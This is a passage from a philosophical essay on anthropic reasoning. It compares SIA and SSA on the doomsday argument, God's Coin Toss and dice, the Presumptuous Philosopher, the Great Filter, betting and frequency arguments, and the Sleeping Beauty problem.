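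An unmodified doomsday calculation makes double six almost certain. Your presence in the small room multiplies the odds by about 90,000, raising the probability from 1/36 to 0.9996. Leslie rejects this result if you know for sure that the dice are fair, because the probability that they will land double six is then exactly 1/36 and being in the small room gives you no reason to think otherwise.

This is the answer SIA gives. It is also the long-run figure, because if God repeated the procedure endlessly, one in thirty-six small-room occupants would be there in a round where the dice landed double six. So for a single throw of undetermined dice, Leslie accepts the kind of odds he had told us to ignore for a single toss of a coin that had already landed.

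If you have strong reasons to suspect that the dice are loaded, however, Leslie says that they have probably landed double six. The reasoning is the same as with the dog. Over many throws, if the dice almost always land double six, almost everyone whose existence depends on them is in a small room. If the dice are fair, only about one person in 87,500 is. Being in the small room therefore raises your confidence that the dice favour double six, and so that they landed that way. Leslie gives no calculation, and the size of the effect depends on how likely you thought each possible bias was beforehand.

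This is why he says that indeterminism weakens the argument but doesn't destroy it. Unlike someone who knows that the dice are fair, we never know humanity's exact chance of surviving for a given number of years, and wherever that chance is uncertain, our early position can still lower our estimate of it. But the argument can no longer override a risk that we do know.

Leslie (1997), in *Observer-relative chances and the doomsday argument*, allows that the argument is weaker without a guaranteed fact about how many humans there will be, but thinks it can still warn us against believing that a long future "is as good as determined". That warning makes sense even if nothing is settled, because if some early breakthrough made our survival for millions of years all but certain, nearly every way that history could unfold would leave us among the very first humans. Leslie (1999), in *Risking human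 extinction*, calls the world probably indeterministic and still asks people to raise their estimates of the threats, while granting that we may well have a good chance of surviving the next five centuries. This concession fits the modest size of his revision, from 5% to 40%, although he never derived that figure.

By 2008 he was relying on the concession. He had defended the possibility of an infinitely long afterlife, which doomsday reasoning seems to rule out by making us implausibly early. Leslie (2008), in *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument*, replies that in a non-deterministic world such reasoning may be unable to deliver a strongly pessimistic conclusion. (His other reply is that it may break down for infinite sequences.)

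### Whether determinism makes any difference

Several critics accept Leslie's answer for the fair dice but reject his explanation of it. In a mailing-list post, *Doomsday argument & Shooting Room*, Hanson (1996) calls the appeal to non-determinism "sloppy thinking". He agrees that a known chance of 1/36 stays at 1/36, and that Leslie may be right about the force of the argument given how ignorant we actually are. In his view, knowing the chance blocks the shift in the dice case.

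McCutcheon explains why. Under determinism, the initial conditions and the laws together fix everything that follows, but the initial conditions could still have been different. Suppose a machine throws God's dice, and the result depends on the exact speed and angle at which they leave it. If the dice are fair, about one in thirty-six of the possible starting conditions leads to double six. Every possible starting condition puts people in the small room. If you don't know which one is actual, you learn no more from being in the small room than you did when the dice were undetermined, so the probability of double six is still 1/36. On McCutcheon's diagnosis, Leslie confused what earlier events determine with what could not have been otherwise.

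The objection is stronger if God has two devices, a computer program that produces pseudo-random numbers and a detector that measures radioactive decay, which we can assume for the moment is radically undetermined. Both give double six one time in thirty-six, and the occupants of the small room have the same information in either case. Yet Leslie has to put the chance that the next room is empty at 0.9996 for the program and 1/36 for the decay, so the occupants would have to find out which device God used before they could estimate that chance.

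The timing of the throw also raises a difficulty for Leslie. Suppose you are already in the small room when God throws the undetermined dice, and you hear them land without seeing the result. There is now a fact about whether the big room will fill. If the probability was 1/36 only because there was no such fact, it should jump to nearly 1 when you hear the dice land, although you have learned nothing about the numbers. If it stays at 1/36, a settled fact is not enough to produce the shift.

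McCutcheon counts Bostrom as an ally on this point, and Bostrom does say, in a note to *The Doomsday Argument*, that he doesn't accept that indeterminism would seriously weaken the argument. But the two agree only that determinism is irrelevant, and they draw opposite conclusions from it. McCutcheon extends the cancellation that Leslie allows for undetermined fair dice to deterministic ones. A follower of SSA with no outsiders to consider extends the shift that Leslie defends for a settled coin toss to undetermined dice, so a single fair throw should leave you at 0.9996. On either view, Leslie can't keep both his 0.990 for God's Coin Toss and his 1/36 for God's dice, because the chance is known in both cases and they differ only in whether the future is open.

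## Olum's case that the number of runs should not matter

Under SIA, a person in one of rooms 1 to 10 gives heads a probability of one half whether God tosses the coin once or a billion times. Olum thinks this is correct. In his view, Leslie's trouble with single and repeated tosses begins when he treats people who would have existed if the coin had landed the other way differently from people who actually exist. If possible and actual observers count alike, one toss gives the same answer as many. Olum argues for this mainly by describing experiments on ordinary volunteers and asking which of them God's Coin Toss resembles.

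### Two ways to choose the subjects

A million volunteers wait in separate rooms, and you are one of them. In Protocol 1, the experimenter tosses a fair coin. On heads she draws ten volunteers at random and puts them in rooms 1 to 10, and on tails she draws a thousand and puts them in rooms 1 to 1,000. Your chance of being drawn is ten in a million on heads and a thousand in a million on tails, so if she takes you to a numbered room, you should be 0.990 confident that the coin landed tails. If you then learn that your room is between 1 and 10, your confidence in tails should return to one half. The size of the pool makes no difference, because it divides both chances.

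In Protocol 2, the experimenter promises you a place before she tosses the coin. If it lands heads, she takes you and nine others. If it lands tails, she takes you and 999 others. She assigns the rooms at random. Being taken to a room gives you no evidence about the coin, since you knew it would happen. Your confidence in heads stays at one half until you see your door, and a number from 1 to 10 raises it to 0.990.

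Both answers are uncontroversial, so the dispute is about which protocol is like being created. Olum chooses Protocol 1 because everybody in God's rooms has the same information and can reason in the same way. Protocol 2 can't give all the occupants the same information, because heads fills only ten rooms. The experimenter can therefore promise places to at most ten people, and if the coin lands tails, at least 990 occupants had no promise. Suppose only you were promised a place, and you and another volunteer are both in low-numbered rooms. Heads left nine places for people without a promise, all in low-numbered rooms. Tails left 999, of which on average 9.99 were in low-numbered rooms. The other volunteer should therefore give heads a probability of 9/(9 + 9.99), or 0.474, while you give it 0.990.

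Olum argues that although you exist, and so must have been chosen, this doesn't mean you were guaranteed to be chosen. A volunteer in Protocol 1 can also see that the experimenter chose her, but she had no such guarantee. For Protocol 2 to match your situation, you would have to believe that God was bound to create you whichever way the coin fell, and that on tails he also created hundreds of people whom he was not bound to create.

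This argument works against anyone who defends the doomsday shift by claiming such a guarantee, but a follower of SSA doesn't have to claim one. She can say that there was no pool of unborn people, so being created is unlike being drawn and neither protocol fits. Her rule also respects Olum's symmetry, because it gives everyone in a low-numbered room the same 0.990. The symmetry rules out a private guarantee, but Olum still needs the separate premise that possible people form something like a pool.

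Olum supports this with a case in which tails creates ten billion people and heads creates some smaller number, N. Before you see a room number, SIA gives heads a probability of N/(N + 10 billion), which falls smoothly to zero as N does. SSA gives heads one half whenever N is at least one, but zero when N is zero, because you exist and heads would have created nobody. Olum finds this sudden drop suspicious, but it depends on there being nobody else in the reference class. If ten billion bystanders exist whichever way the coin lands, SSA's probability for heads is already about two in ten billion when N is one, so there is no sudden drop at zero.

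Olum also replaces some of the people with chimpanzees. On heads God creates ten humans, and on tails he creates ten humans in rooms 1 to 10 and 990 chimpanzees in the rest. You are a human in a low-numbered room. Under SSA your credence in heads should be 0.990 if chimpanzees belong in your reference class and 0.5 if they don't, so you have to decide what chimpanzees can understand before you can assign a probability to heads. Under SIA the answer is one half either way. If God had created both sets instead of tossing a coin, you wouldn't need to decide whether chimpanzees belong in your reference class, because you already know that you aren't one.

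### A guarantee that covers many runs

Olum criticizes the doomsday argument for "nonrepeatability", because the doomsday shift fades under SSA when God tosses the coin repeatedly. He shows that the shift can fade even with the guarantee in Protocol 2. If the experimenter performs the experiment many times and promises only that you will be a subject in one of the runs, with an equal chance of being any of the subjects, the arithmetic is the same as for SSA with everyone in the reference class. After many runs, a low room number therefore leaves your probability of heads close to one half.

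To keep it at 0.990, she would have to promise you a place in a particular run, such as the seventh. You would then learn nothing from the other runs, however many there were. So the doomsday argument for humanity must assume that you were bound to exist as a human, not just that you were bound to exist, even though you might have belonged to some other civilisation. Leslie assumes this by taking your human birth for granted, but Bostrom's rule about outsiders forbids it.

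Olum concludes that Leslie's argument requires a single universe. Leslie accepts this and sets the long-run bets aside, which Olum sees as a sign that something is wrong.

### Civilisations that nobody can contact

Bostrom includes outsiders, and in *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking* (1999) he accepts that the existence of many aliens would weaken the shift and that an infinite number would remove it. Olum objects that our prospects would then depend on whether other civilisations exist, even in regions of the universe that can never communicate with us.

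The bystander formula gives the size of the effect. Suppose humanity will total either 200 billion people or 200 trillion, with even odds beforehand. If nobody else exists, the probability of the smaller total under SSA is 0.999. If 200 trillion other observers exist whatever happens to us, it is 0.666, and if there are a hundred times as many, it is 0.502. A cosmologist who persuaded you that this larger number of observers exists would roughly halve your estimate of the probability of early extinction, without telling you anything about asteroids, wars or diseases.

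A follower of SSA can reply that remote civilisations change how much we can infer from our birth rank, even though they don't change what will happen to us. Evidence often bears on things it can't influence. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer who defended Leslie's and Bostrom's side against Olum, separates two kinds of remote region. Some are out of contact only for now, because their light hasn't had time to reach us, and in *Is Many Likelier than Few?* (2001) he sees no difficulty in counting the people there. Others lie beyond a cosmic event horizon, which no signal will ever cross in our direction, and he is unsure whether to count their inhabitants at all. Including them may reduce the doomsday shift from its full size to almost nothing.

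Under SIA, you don't have to make this decision when estimating humanity's chances, because you end up with your original prior regardless of who else exists. But unreachable observers still affect what a follower of SIA believes about the universe.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is a thought experiment set in 2100. Physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, the other a trillion trillion trillion. Both universes are finite, and the theoretical evidence favours neither. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment that will refute one of the theories when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary. He argues that because he exists and the second theory implies a trillion times as many observers, that theory is about a trillion times likelier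 to be true.

The philosopher is applying SIA correctly. Nobody in the story knows their place in the order of all observers in the cosmos, so no early birth rank cancels the weighting. Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the two theories were about equally likely before anyone counted observers. He argues that if a single accepted theory implied that both kinds of universe existed, some a trillion times larger than others, we would all agree with the philosopher that we were probably in one of the larger ones. Olum reasons about rival theories, and about the two results of God's toss, as he would about coexisting universes.

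Olum also suggests that the two theories might not have been equally likely to begin with. Suppose a crank believes that every planet has 10 to the power of 10^100 copies of itself on "other planes". By SIA, the crank is almost certainly right unless the theory's prior probability is smaller than one in that number. Olum compares this with a stranger who asks you for a dollar today and promises ten tomorrow. You refuse, and you would still refuse if the stranger promised ten million, so your confidence in the promise must fall at least as fast as the payoff rises. Perhaps the prior probability of a theory should likewise fall in proportion to the size of the universe it describes. The philosopher's factor of a trillion would then cancel, and we would have to choose between the theories on other grounds.

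Ćirković replied that he would hand over the dollar if he had no other reason to distrust the stranger. He thought a slot machine would be a fairer comparison because it has no motive to cheat, and a bigger advertised prize makes a slot machine more attractive. He also raised the case of infinite universes. If SIA favours theories in proportion to their populations, any theory with infinitely many observers beats every finite rival before anyone has made any astronomical observations.

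Bostrom and Ćirković replied to Olum in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* (2003). They object that the preference for simplicity in science favors fewer independent assumptions, not less space or matter. Cosmologists are not reluctant to believe in enormous universes, and a majority probably think the universe is infinite. In any case, the story stipulates that the physicists have good theoretical reasons for even odds, so changing the odds avoids the question.

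Their second story targets the proposed prior itself. In 2200 the choice is between two new theories that agree about the size of the universe but differ by a factor of a trillion in how densely observers populate it. A penalty on large universes treats the two theories alike, so the philosopher again favours the more populous one by a trillion to one. This time the physicists offer him a bet on an experiment, in which he wins a thousand dollars if he is right and loses ten thousand if he is wrong. He accepts and loses. The experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of misleading everyone, so his odds fall only to a million to one, and he confidently takes the same bet on a second experiment.

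The story is embarrassing, but evidence can still change the philosopher's mind. If the second experiment also goes against him, and its errors are independent of the first's, he will give the two theories even odds. A third will leave him a million to one against the theory he first favoured. He is also unusually certain of SIA. Matthew Adelstein, in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024), points out that nobody should be completely sure of it, given how much philosophers disagree about it. Someone who gives a 10% chance that SIA is wrong, and would give the two theories even odds if it were, starts with about 5% on the less populous theory, so the first experiment would convince them that this theory is true.

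Olum could try to block the second story by penalising theories for the number of observers they imply instead of the amount of space. Bostrom and Ćirković show that this penalty would exactly cancel SIA's weighting, leaving nothing to offset your early birth rank, so the whole doomsday shift would return. Olum's own penalty on size leaves his answer to the doomsday argument intact, because a long-lived humanity doesn't require a larger universe than a short-lived one. For the same reason, it doesn't block the philosopher's conclusion in the second story.

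Bostrom and Ćirković call SIA "a blind alley", but they don't endorse the doomsday argument either. They prefer Bostrom's later theory, which assigns a reference class to each moment of a person's life and lets that class vary with what the person knows at the time. On that theory, the doomsday shift depends on assumptions about reference classes that people are free to reject. The theory avoids both unwelcome results by leaving much to the reasoner's choice.

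### Which confident predictions are harder to accept

SSA also leads to presumptuous conclusions. In one of Olum's examples, a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, which would do great damage on Earth without killing everyone. We make a binding plan to colonise space if it explodes and to stay at home if it doesn't. If colonisation would multiply the total number of humans by a thousand, and only humans are in the reference class, SSA lowers the probability of the explosion from 90% to under 1%. This holds even if the star has already exploded and the light is still on its way.

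Ćirković defends the reasoning by distinguishing a physical chance from a person's degree of belief. The plan doesn't affect the star, only what somebody at our point in history should expect. He sees no danger of a time-travel paradox, since nothing in the story lets us prevent the event from which we drew the inference. Adelstein answers that the degree of belief is what seems wrong. He imagines a device that will destroy the world if a random number generator, which picks a whole number from 1 to 50, produces 47. With a population ratio of 1,000 and no outsiders, SSA raises the probability of 47 from 2% to 95%. It is hard to see how anyone who knew the generator was working properly could believe that.

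Under SIA the probability stays at 2%, because the same number of people are in your position whichever number the generator picks later. SIA does allow similar inferences about the past. If a poker game a century ago would have led to a vastly larger population only after a run of very improbable hands, a follower of SIA may conclude that those hands were dealt. Adelstein accepts this. He says we often infer improbable past events, such as Caesar crossing the Rubicon, from the evidence they left, but a future event can't explain evidence we already have.

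The two kinds of presumption do differ in this way, but the difference assumes that a larger population explains your existence, which SSA denies. Adelstein argues for the assumption with an example in which eggs play the same role as Olum's pool of volunteers. There is an enormous number of eggs, and either all of them hatch into people or only a few million do. If you have hatched, he argues, you should strongly favour the hypothesis that they all hatched. He adds that the inference would be plainly correct if each unhatched person had spent a few seconds thinking about the problem beforehand, and that those few seconds shouldn't make any difference. Someone who agrees with Leslie would say that they do, because a person who thinks inside an egg already exists and could have failed to hatch.

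SSA can also force someone to reject good evidence about the past. In another of Adelstein's cases, archaeologists find evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric people just like us once lived. A follower of SSA has to doubt the finding, because it would be surprising to be born as late as we were if so many people came before us. If the alternative is the usual estimate of about 100 billion, a quadrillion earlier people lowers the odds that the finding is true by a factor of roughly 10,000.

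*The unpresumptuous philosopher* argues that some extreme confidence may be unavoidable, using a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem in which tails leads to a huge number of awakenings. Beauty must be very sure how the coin landed either before or after she learns that this is her first awakening. Under SIA she is sure of tails before she learns this, and under SSA with a narrow reference class she is sure of heads afterward.

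Recent work hasn't ended the disagreement. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith defends SIA as the better rule, and in *A Stranger Priority?* (2022) he says we should consider simply accepting the Presumptuous Philosopher's conclusion. In 2026 Brewer and colleagues took the opposite view. Under their method, which they call Full Indexical Conditioning, the larger universe in Bostrom's first story makes it a trillion times likelier that someone exactly like you exists and a trillion times less likely that a random selection picks that person. The two factors cancel, so the philosopher has no grounds for confidence in the larger universe. The drawback is that the method produces the usual doomsday shift. They also note that being a conscious human is weak evidence that humans make up a large share of all conscious beings, and that the hypothesis fitting this evidence best is that you are the only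 conscious being.

For the question of humanity's survival, SSA's drawback seems more serious than SIA's in a single small world. SSA overrides known chances, such as those of the random number generator, which are the probabilities we have most reason to trust. SIA leaves known chances of future events alone and overrides judgments about which cosmological theory is true, where even odds often reflect little more than ignorance. But this doesn't answer the second story, and the comparison changes as the universe gets larger. If a great many other civilisations exist and their fates are independent of ours, SSA gives nearly the same estimate of our survival as SIA, and someone who accepts SSA doesn't have to share the philosopher's confidence about physics.

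### Why an empty sky makes SIA pessimistic

SIA favours theories that fill the universe with observers, yet astronomers have found no sign of any but us. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) describes this conflict as a version of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens, and concludes that supporters of SIA need some mechanism that suppresses observers. If that mechanism acts on civilisations at about our stage, SIA implies a danger ahead of us.

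Katja Grace drew this conclusion in *SIA doomsday* (2010). She started from the Great Filter, which is whatever makes it so unlikely that lifeless matter on a planet will give rise to a civilisation that spreads through space. The filter may lie behind us, for instance if life hardly ever begins. It may also lie ahead, if civilisations like ours nearly always destroy themselves.

Robin Hanson set out Katja Grace's diagram in *Very Bad News* (2010). It has three planets, and the filter stops two of them at one of three equally likely steps: before life begins, before intelligence evolves or before space colonisation. If the filter acts at either of the first two steps, one planet reaches our stage. If it acts before colonisation, all three do. Across the three possibilities, five civilisations reach our stage, and three of those five have the filter ahead of them. SIA therefore raises the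 probability of a late filter from 1/3 to 3/5, and the chance that our own planet gets stopped from 2/9 to 2/5. Hanson had favoured SIA partly because it blocked the usual doomsday argument, and he wrote that he now drastically raised his estimate of the risk to humanity.

Larger numbers make the shift much stronger. On one hypothesis, one planet in a trillion reaches our stage and half of the resulting civilisations colonise space. On the other, one planet in a thousand reaches our stage and one in two billion of the resulting civilisations colonises space. Both imply the same number of colonising civilisations, so the sky looks equally empty. But the second has a billion times as many civilisations in our position, so SIA multiplies its odds relative to the first by a billion.

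A late filter puts more people in our position than an early one does, so the cancellation that defeats the ordinary doomsday argument doesn't happen here. In God's Coin Toss, by contrast, the same number of people are in your position whichever way the coin lands. The argument also depends on our not knowing where the filter is. If we knew that exactly half of all civilisations at our stage survive, our chance of survival under SIA would be one half, however many such civilisations there were.

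Rejecting SIA does not reliably avoid the late-filter conclusion. In the example above, suppose each colonising civilisation has a thousand times as many people as one that stops at our stage. On the early-filter hypothesis only about one person in 500 lives at our stage, and on the late-filter hypothesis nearly everyone does, so SSA with a universal reference class favours the late filter by a factor of about 500. *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (Grace, 2010) compared SIA, SSA and Neal's method of conditioning on everything you know. SIA and Neal's method reliably raised the estimated risk of extinction, while SSA's result depended on some of the parameters.

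The most promising replies question whether an empty sky is evidence of a filter. Stuart Armstrong at first found no flaw in the argument, but in *SIA won't doom you* he objected that it ignores time. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, and silence is evidence of a filter only if other civilisations have had time to reach us. If many of them arose at about the same time as we did, the universe could be crowded and still look empty. By the estimates in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, someone who accepts SIA should be almost certain that we will meet other civilisations if we leave our galaxy, and should expect them to have settled about 95% of the reachable universe before we arrive. The large population that SIA favours could therefore consist of civilisations we haven't met yet, so SIA doesn't require nearly everyone at our stage to die.

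Another reply uses SIA's preference for large populations against the late filter. A civilisation that survived and spread might run detailed simulations of its own early history, containing people with the same experiences as us. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* explains that such simulations could greatly outnumber the civilisations that a late filter leaves at our stage. If so, SIA would favour the hypothesis that we live in a simulation, which removes the prediction of doom.

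Adelstein adds that SIA supports belief in an infinite universe, where infinitely many people are in our position whether the filter is early or late, so the totals favour neither. But comparing the number of such people per unit volume of space gives Grace's result again, so the reply depends on whether SIA should use the total number of observers or their density.

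## What long-run frequencies and bets can settle

An obvious way to settle a disputed probability is to repeat the experiment and count. Suppose God tosses the coin 2,000 times and it lands heads 1,000 times. The 1,000 heads runs contain 10,000 people, all in rooms 1 to 10. The 1,000 tails runs contain a million people, of whom 10,000 are in rooms 1 to 10. So half of the 20,000 people in rooms 1 to 10 are in heads runs.

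Now suppose a visitor goes to each run, picks one occupant at random and writes down the room number. She writes a number from 1 to 10 in all 1,000 heads runs, but in only about ten of the tails runs. Heads runs therefore account for 1,000 of the roughly 1,010 numbers from 1 to 10, a fraction of about 100/101, or 0.990.

The answers that SIA and SSA give for a single toss, 0.5 and 0.990, are therefore both correct long-run frequencies. Counting people weights each run by its number of occupants, while the visitor's notebook has one entry per run. Repeating the toss can't settle which answer is right until you decide whether to count people or runs.

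Brewer and colleagues, whose method produces the usual doomsday shift, compare it to a procedure like the visitor's. Imagine a detailed simulation of a universe. If any beings arise, the program picks one at random and reports its details to you. The draw expresses only that you have no reason to expect to be one observer rather than another, and they don't believe anyone literally drew you. But that symmetry holds among the observers within a single universe, so it doesn't determine whether a universe with a thousand observers should produce one report or a thousand, which is what SSA and SIA disagree about.

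### A stake for each person or for each run

The same choice arises with bets. Suppose a bookmaker sells everyone in rooms 1 to 10 a ticket that pays $1 if that person's coin landed heads. Over the 2,000 runs he sells 20,000 tickets and 10,000 of them pay, so the buyers break even at 50 cents a ticket. At 99 cents a ticket, they would lose $9,800 in total.

To make 99 cents the fair price, the bookmaker instead has to fix the total stake for each run, issuing tickets with a combined face value of $1 and dividing them equally among all the occupants. Each occupant's ticket then has a face value of ten cents if the coin landed heads and a tenth of a cent if it landed tails, and the buyers can't see which. People in low-numbered rooms hold $1,000 of tickets in the heads runs and $10 in the tails runs, so they break even at 99 cents on the dollar.

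A follower of SIA pays the right price in both games. In the second, she gives heads a probability of one half but knows that her ticket is a hundred times bigger if the coin landed heads. Someone who uses the single-toss figure of 0.990 in these games and considers only her own winnings overpays in both. With 2,000 runs and everyone in the reference class, SSA also gives about one half, so this overpayment doesn't refute it. Leslie, who defends 0.990 for one toss, refuses to judge a single toss by the bets that would pay in a long series.

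### Armstrong's separate questions

Stuart Armstrong concludes that the rival rules give correct answers to different questions. In *Anthropic probabilities*, he imagines a process that creates, with equal probability, either a small universe with one copy of you or a large universe with many, say a hundred. If the process repeats many times, the proportion of your copies that are in large universes approaches 100/101, the probability SIA gives. Among the universes that contain a copy of you, the proportion that are large approaches one half, the probability SSA gives.

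A third question gives the answer of Neal's method, which conditions on the existence of somebody with exactly your memories. Each copy of you watches its own sequence of random bits, and you ask what proportion of the universes containing someone who has seen exactly your bits are large. Before any bits appear, the answer is one half. After one bit it is two thirds, because a large universe almost certainly contains someone who saw the same bit, while a small one does only half the time. After ten bits it is 0.990. The answer rises whatever the bits are, and Armstrong counts this predictable rise as a fault because your probability today should equal the average of what you expect it to be tomorrow. He also objects that the answer to the SSA question depends on who counts as a version of you, and that the answer to the SIA question can drift predictably if the number of identical copies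 changes over time.

*Solving the Doomsday argument* applies the idea to birth rank, which Armstrong puts at 108.5 billion. He asks what proportion of people with this rank live in a small universe, where humanity ends fairly soon. If small and large universes are equally common, the answer is one half. The doomsday shift appears if you instead pick one human at random from each universe and look only at the universes where that human has this rank. With total populations of 200 billion and 200 trillion, 1,000 in 1,001 of those universes are small. Armstrong says this would be the right approach for someone whom a time traveller had picked at random from all the humans who will ever live. Being picked would be a bad sign for the future, and being passed over a very slightly good one. Since no time traveller has picked us, he concludes that the doomsday argument fails.

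A person in a numbered room may find this evasive, because she needs one degree of belief that her coin landed heads, not separate answers to different questions. *Revisiting the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2024) makes a similar demand in a related puzzle. It finds that two rival answers are both mathematically possible, but argues that an observer with exactly the same information as the subject must share her single degree of belief. One of Armstrong's readers thought that experience could supply the answer. He reasoned that if tiny copying events happen to us every second, they must produce some stable frequency, which our memories would record. But different copies would remember different sequences of events, so we would again have to choose between counting copies and counting histories.

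Armstrong replies that a person needs a single answer when she has to act, and that her aims then determine which question she should answer. The tickets that pay $1 to anyone in rooms 1 to 10 whose coin landed heads are an example. Someone who wants the largest total winnings for all the people the coin created should pay up to 50 cents, because there are ten buyers whether the coin lands heads or tails. Someone who wants the highest average winnings should pay up to 99 cents, because a loss by ten people in a thousand hardly lowers the average. This approach works well for decisions but is less helpful to someone who is merely curious about the coin.

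Another reader doubted that Armstrong's preferred question would let us do science. Suppose the universe is infinite and its background radiation is at 30 kelvin, not the 3 kelvin we measure. Infinitely many people in it will still have measured 3 kelvin every time by chance, so counting people like us can't rule that universe out. Comparing proportions of observers does rule it out, but it also favours universes in which most civilisations die early. Armstrong admitted he had no general solution for infinite universes, and defended his question only where the numbers are finite and comparable.

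### One half or one third

The Sleeping Beauty problem, which Neal used to argue for a wide reference class, raises the same dispute with only one person. Beauty wakes on Monday and, only if a coin lands tails, again on Tuesday with no memory of Monday. The question is how confident she should be in heads when she wakes. Each waking corresponds to a person in God's Coin Toss, Monday corresponds to rooms 1 to 10, and the population ratio is 2.

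The philosopher David Lewis argued that Beauty should give heads a probability of one half when she wakes. She knew on Sunday that she would wake whichever way the coin landed, so waking tells her nothing new. Adam Elga, who brought the problem to philosophers' attention in 2000, answered one third. In a passage quoted in *Sleeping Kelly* (Abramowitz, 2025), Elga notes that over many repetitions of the experiment, about a third of her wakings would follow heads. He adds that this consideration "remains in force" when the experiment is performed just once.

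Elga also had an argument that doesn't depend on repeating the experiment. If the coin landed tails, Beauty can't tell Monday from Tuesday, so she should give those two wakings equal probability. The experimenters could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, after the first waking, so if she is told that it is Monday, she should give heads one half. This makes the heads waking as probable as the Monday waking on tails. All three wakings then have probability one third. Lewis rejected the step about Monday. He held that Beauty should start with one half for heads and raise it to two thirds when she learns that it is Monday, which is the doomsday shift with a population ratio of 2.

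Berry Groisman, in *The end of Sleeping Beauty's nightmare* (2008), argued that each side answers a legitimate question. Suppose an experimenter puts one green ball in a box whenever a coin lands heads and two red balls whenever it lands tails. After many tosses, he has added a green ball on about half of the tosses, but only about a third of the balls in the box are green. Groisman thought Beauty's question is like drawing a ball from the box, while Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, thinks it is like putting one in. On Zhang's view, people who use the frequency argument confuse how often heads occurs with how much it contributes to a total. If a game pays $1 on heads and $2 on tails, a third of the winnings come from heads, but that doesn't make the probability of heads one third.

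The comparison explains what a defender of one half is counting, but it doesn't show that Beauty should count it. She is asking about the waking she is in, whereas a winner isn't in one of the dollars. Zhang's reply to Elga also makes Beauty's answer depend on whether the coin has already landed, which is the same difficulty that Leslie faced with God's dice. If the experimenters toss the coin on Monday night, Zhang allows Beauty to give heads one half when she learns that it is Monday, because she then knows that the toss hasn't happened. On this view, if they tossed it on Sunday, she should give heads two thirds.

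Two works from 2026 argue that being awake is evidence after all. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) makes an argument like Neal's about the Prince, with an outsider who opens Beauty's sealed laboratory and finds her awake. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, gives Beauty a lucid dream each night. Nothing in the dream bears on the coin, so while dreaming she gives heads one half and thinks that it could be Monday or Tuesday. Heads-and-Tuesday then has a probability of one quarter. When the experimenters wake her, she can rule it out, and the probability of heads becomes

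$$\frac{1/4}{1/4+1/2}=\frac{1}{3}$$

A defender of one half can reply that the dreaming Beauty's situation is different, because she has a state of mind on heads-and-Tuesday and the original Beauty may have none. Ackermans answers that the original story never says she doesn't dream. Whether she dreams seems less important than whether an unconscious day can count as a possibility she might have occupied. A similar question is whether you could have been one of the people God never created.

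Schwarz recently defended Lewis's answer by appealing to the average expected accuracy of Beauty's beliefs, and Ackermans criticises this defence too. Measuring accuracy involves the same choice as counting money. Suppose Beauty's penalty at each waking is the square of the gap between her probability for heads and the truth, which is 1 or 0. Her expected total penalty is lowest if she says one third, but if the penalties are first averaged within each experiment, the expected penalty is lowest if she says one half.

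### Repeating Beauty's experiment

Suppose the experimenters repeat the procedure for K weeks with a new toss each week, and Beauty can't tell the weeks apart. Under SSA with all her wakings in the reference class, her credence that this week's toss landed heads changes with K, as the answer in God's Coin Toss did. With two weeks, there is a 1/4 chance that both tosses land heads, which makes every waking a heads waking, and a 1/2 chance that they differ, which makes one waking in three a heads waking. Her credence in heads is therefore 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 5/12.

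| Weeks, K | Probability of heads on waking | After she learns it is Monday, by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.588 |
| 3 | 0.3875 | 0.559 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.517 |
| Limit | 0.333 | 0.5 |

Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, accepts the middle column but rejects the last one. In his "hybrid" model, Beauty assigns heads a probability of one half when she learns that it is Monday, for every K. In the single experiment, her probability for heads is therefore one half both before and after the news.

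Bostrom wants to avoid the near-certainty that both rival answers produce in an extreme version, where tails leads to a million further wakings. He compares Elga's Beauty, who is almost sure of tails when she wakes, to the Presumptuous Philosopher. Lewis's reasoning leads to trouble once Beauty learns that it is Monday. Suppose the experimenters will toss a coin ten times, and Beauty will wake on a million further days unless all ten tosses land heads. On Monday, after telling her the day, someone offers her a bet that wins $1,000 if all ten land heads and loses $100,000 if they don't. The chance of ten heads is 1 in 1,024, but Lewis's rule raises it to 99.8% once she knows the day, so the bet seems worth about $800 to her. Bostrom thinks she would be crazy to take it.

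Staying at one half throughout seems to break Bayes' rule, and Bostrom's own earlier example of one room or two seemed to forbid that. He replies that the usual calculation leaves out a change in Beauty's situation. The moment at which she knows that it is Monday is different from the one before, and at the earlier moment she gave no probability to being in the later one. Once she knows the day, she should compare the moments at which she knows it, and there is one such moment if the coin lands heads and one if it lands tails.

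*Sleeping beauty should remain pure* objects that this apparently gives up Bayesian updating. In the extreme version, Beauty has excluded 99.9999% of the situations she could have been in if the coin landed tails, yet she is as confident in tails as before. Learning anything puts a person into a new moment, so Bostrom needs a criterion for when the change matters. He says that ordinary updating is safe when the change of moment is irrelevant to the hypothesis, but we would have to judge whether it is irrelevant before we could use the rule.

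Bostrom can also use the hybrid model to answer Elga's claim that the long-run frequency carries over to a single experiment. If the experiment is repeated for 3,000 weeks, about a third of Beauty's actual wakings will follow heads, and she knows this in advance. In a single experiment, either all her actual wakings follow heads or none do. Repetition therefore changes what she knows about her actual wakings, so on his view her credence in heads should be one third in the long series and one half in the single case. Elga's followers can answer that the other weeks have nothing to do with this week's coin.

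Suppose Beauty sees the number of the week each time she wakes, but not the day. If her reference class contains only wakings with the same evidence, as in Bostrom's calculations, it covers only the current week, and she should say one half. She will give this answer at all of about 4,500 wakings, though only 1,500 of them follow heads, and all these wakings are actual. To recover one third, she has to count wakings in weeks that she knows are not this one. So Bostrom's distinction between actual and possible wakings doesn't by itself give one third, and SSA again needs a wide reference class to match the frequency.

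### Whether bets can decide

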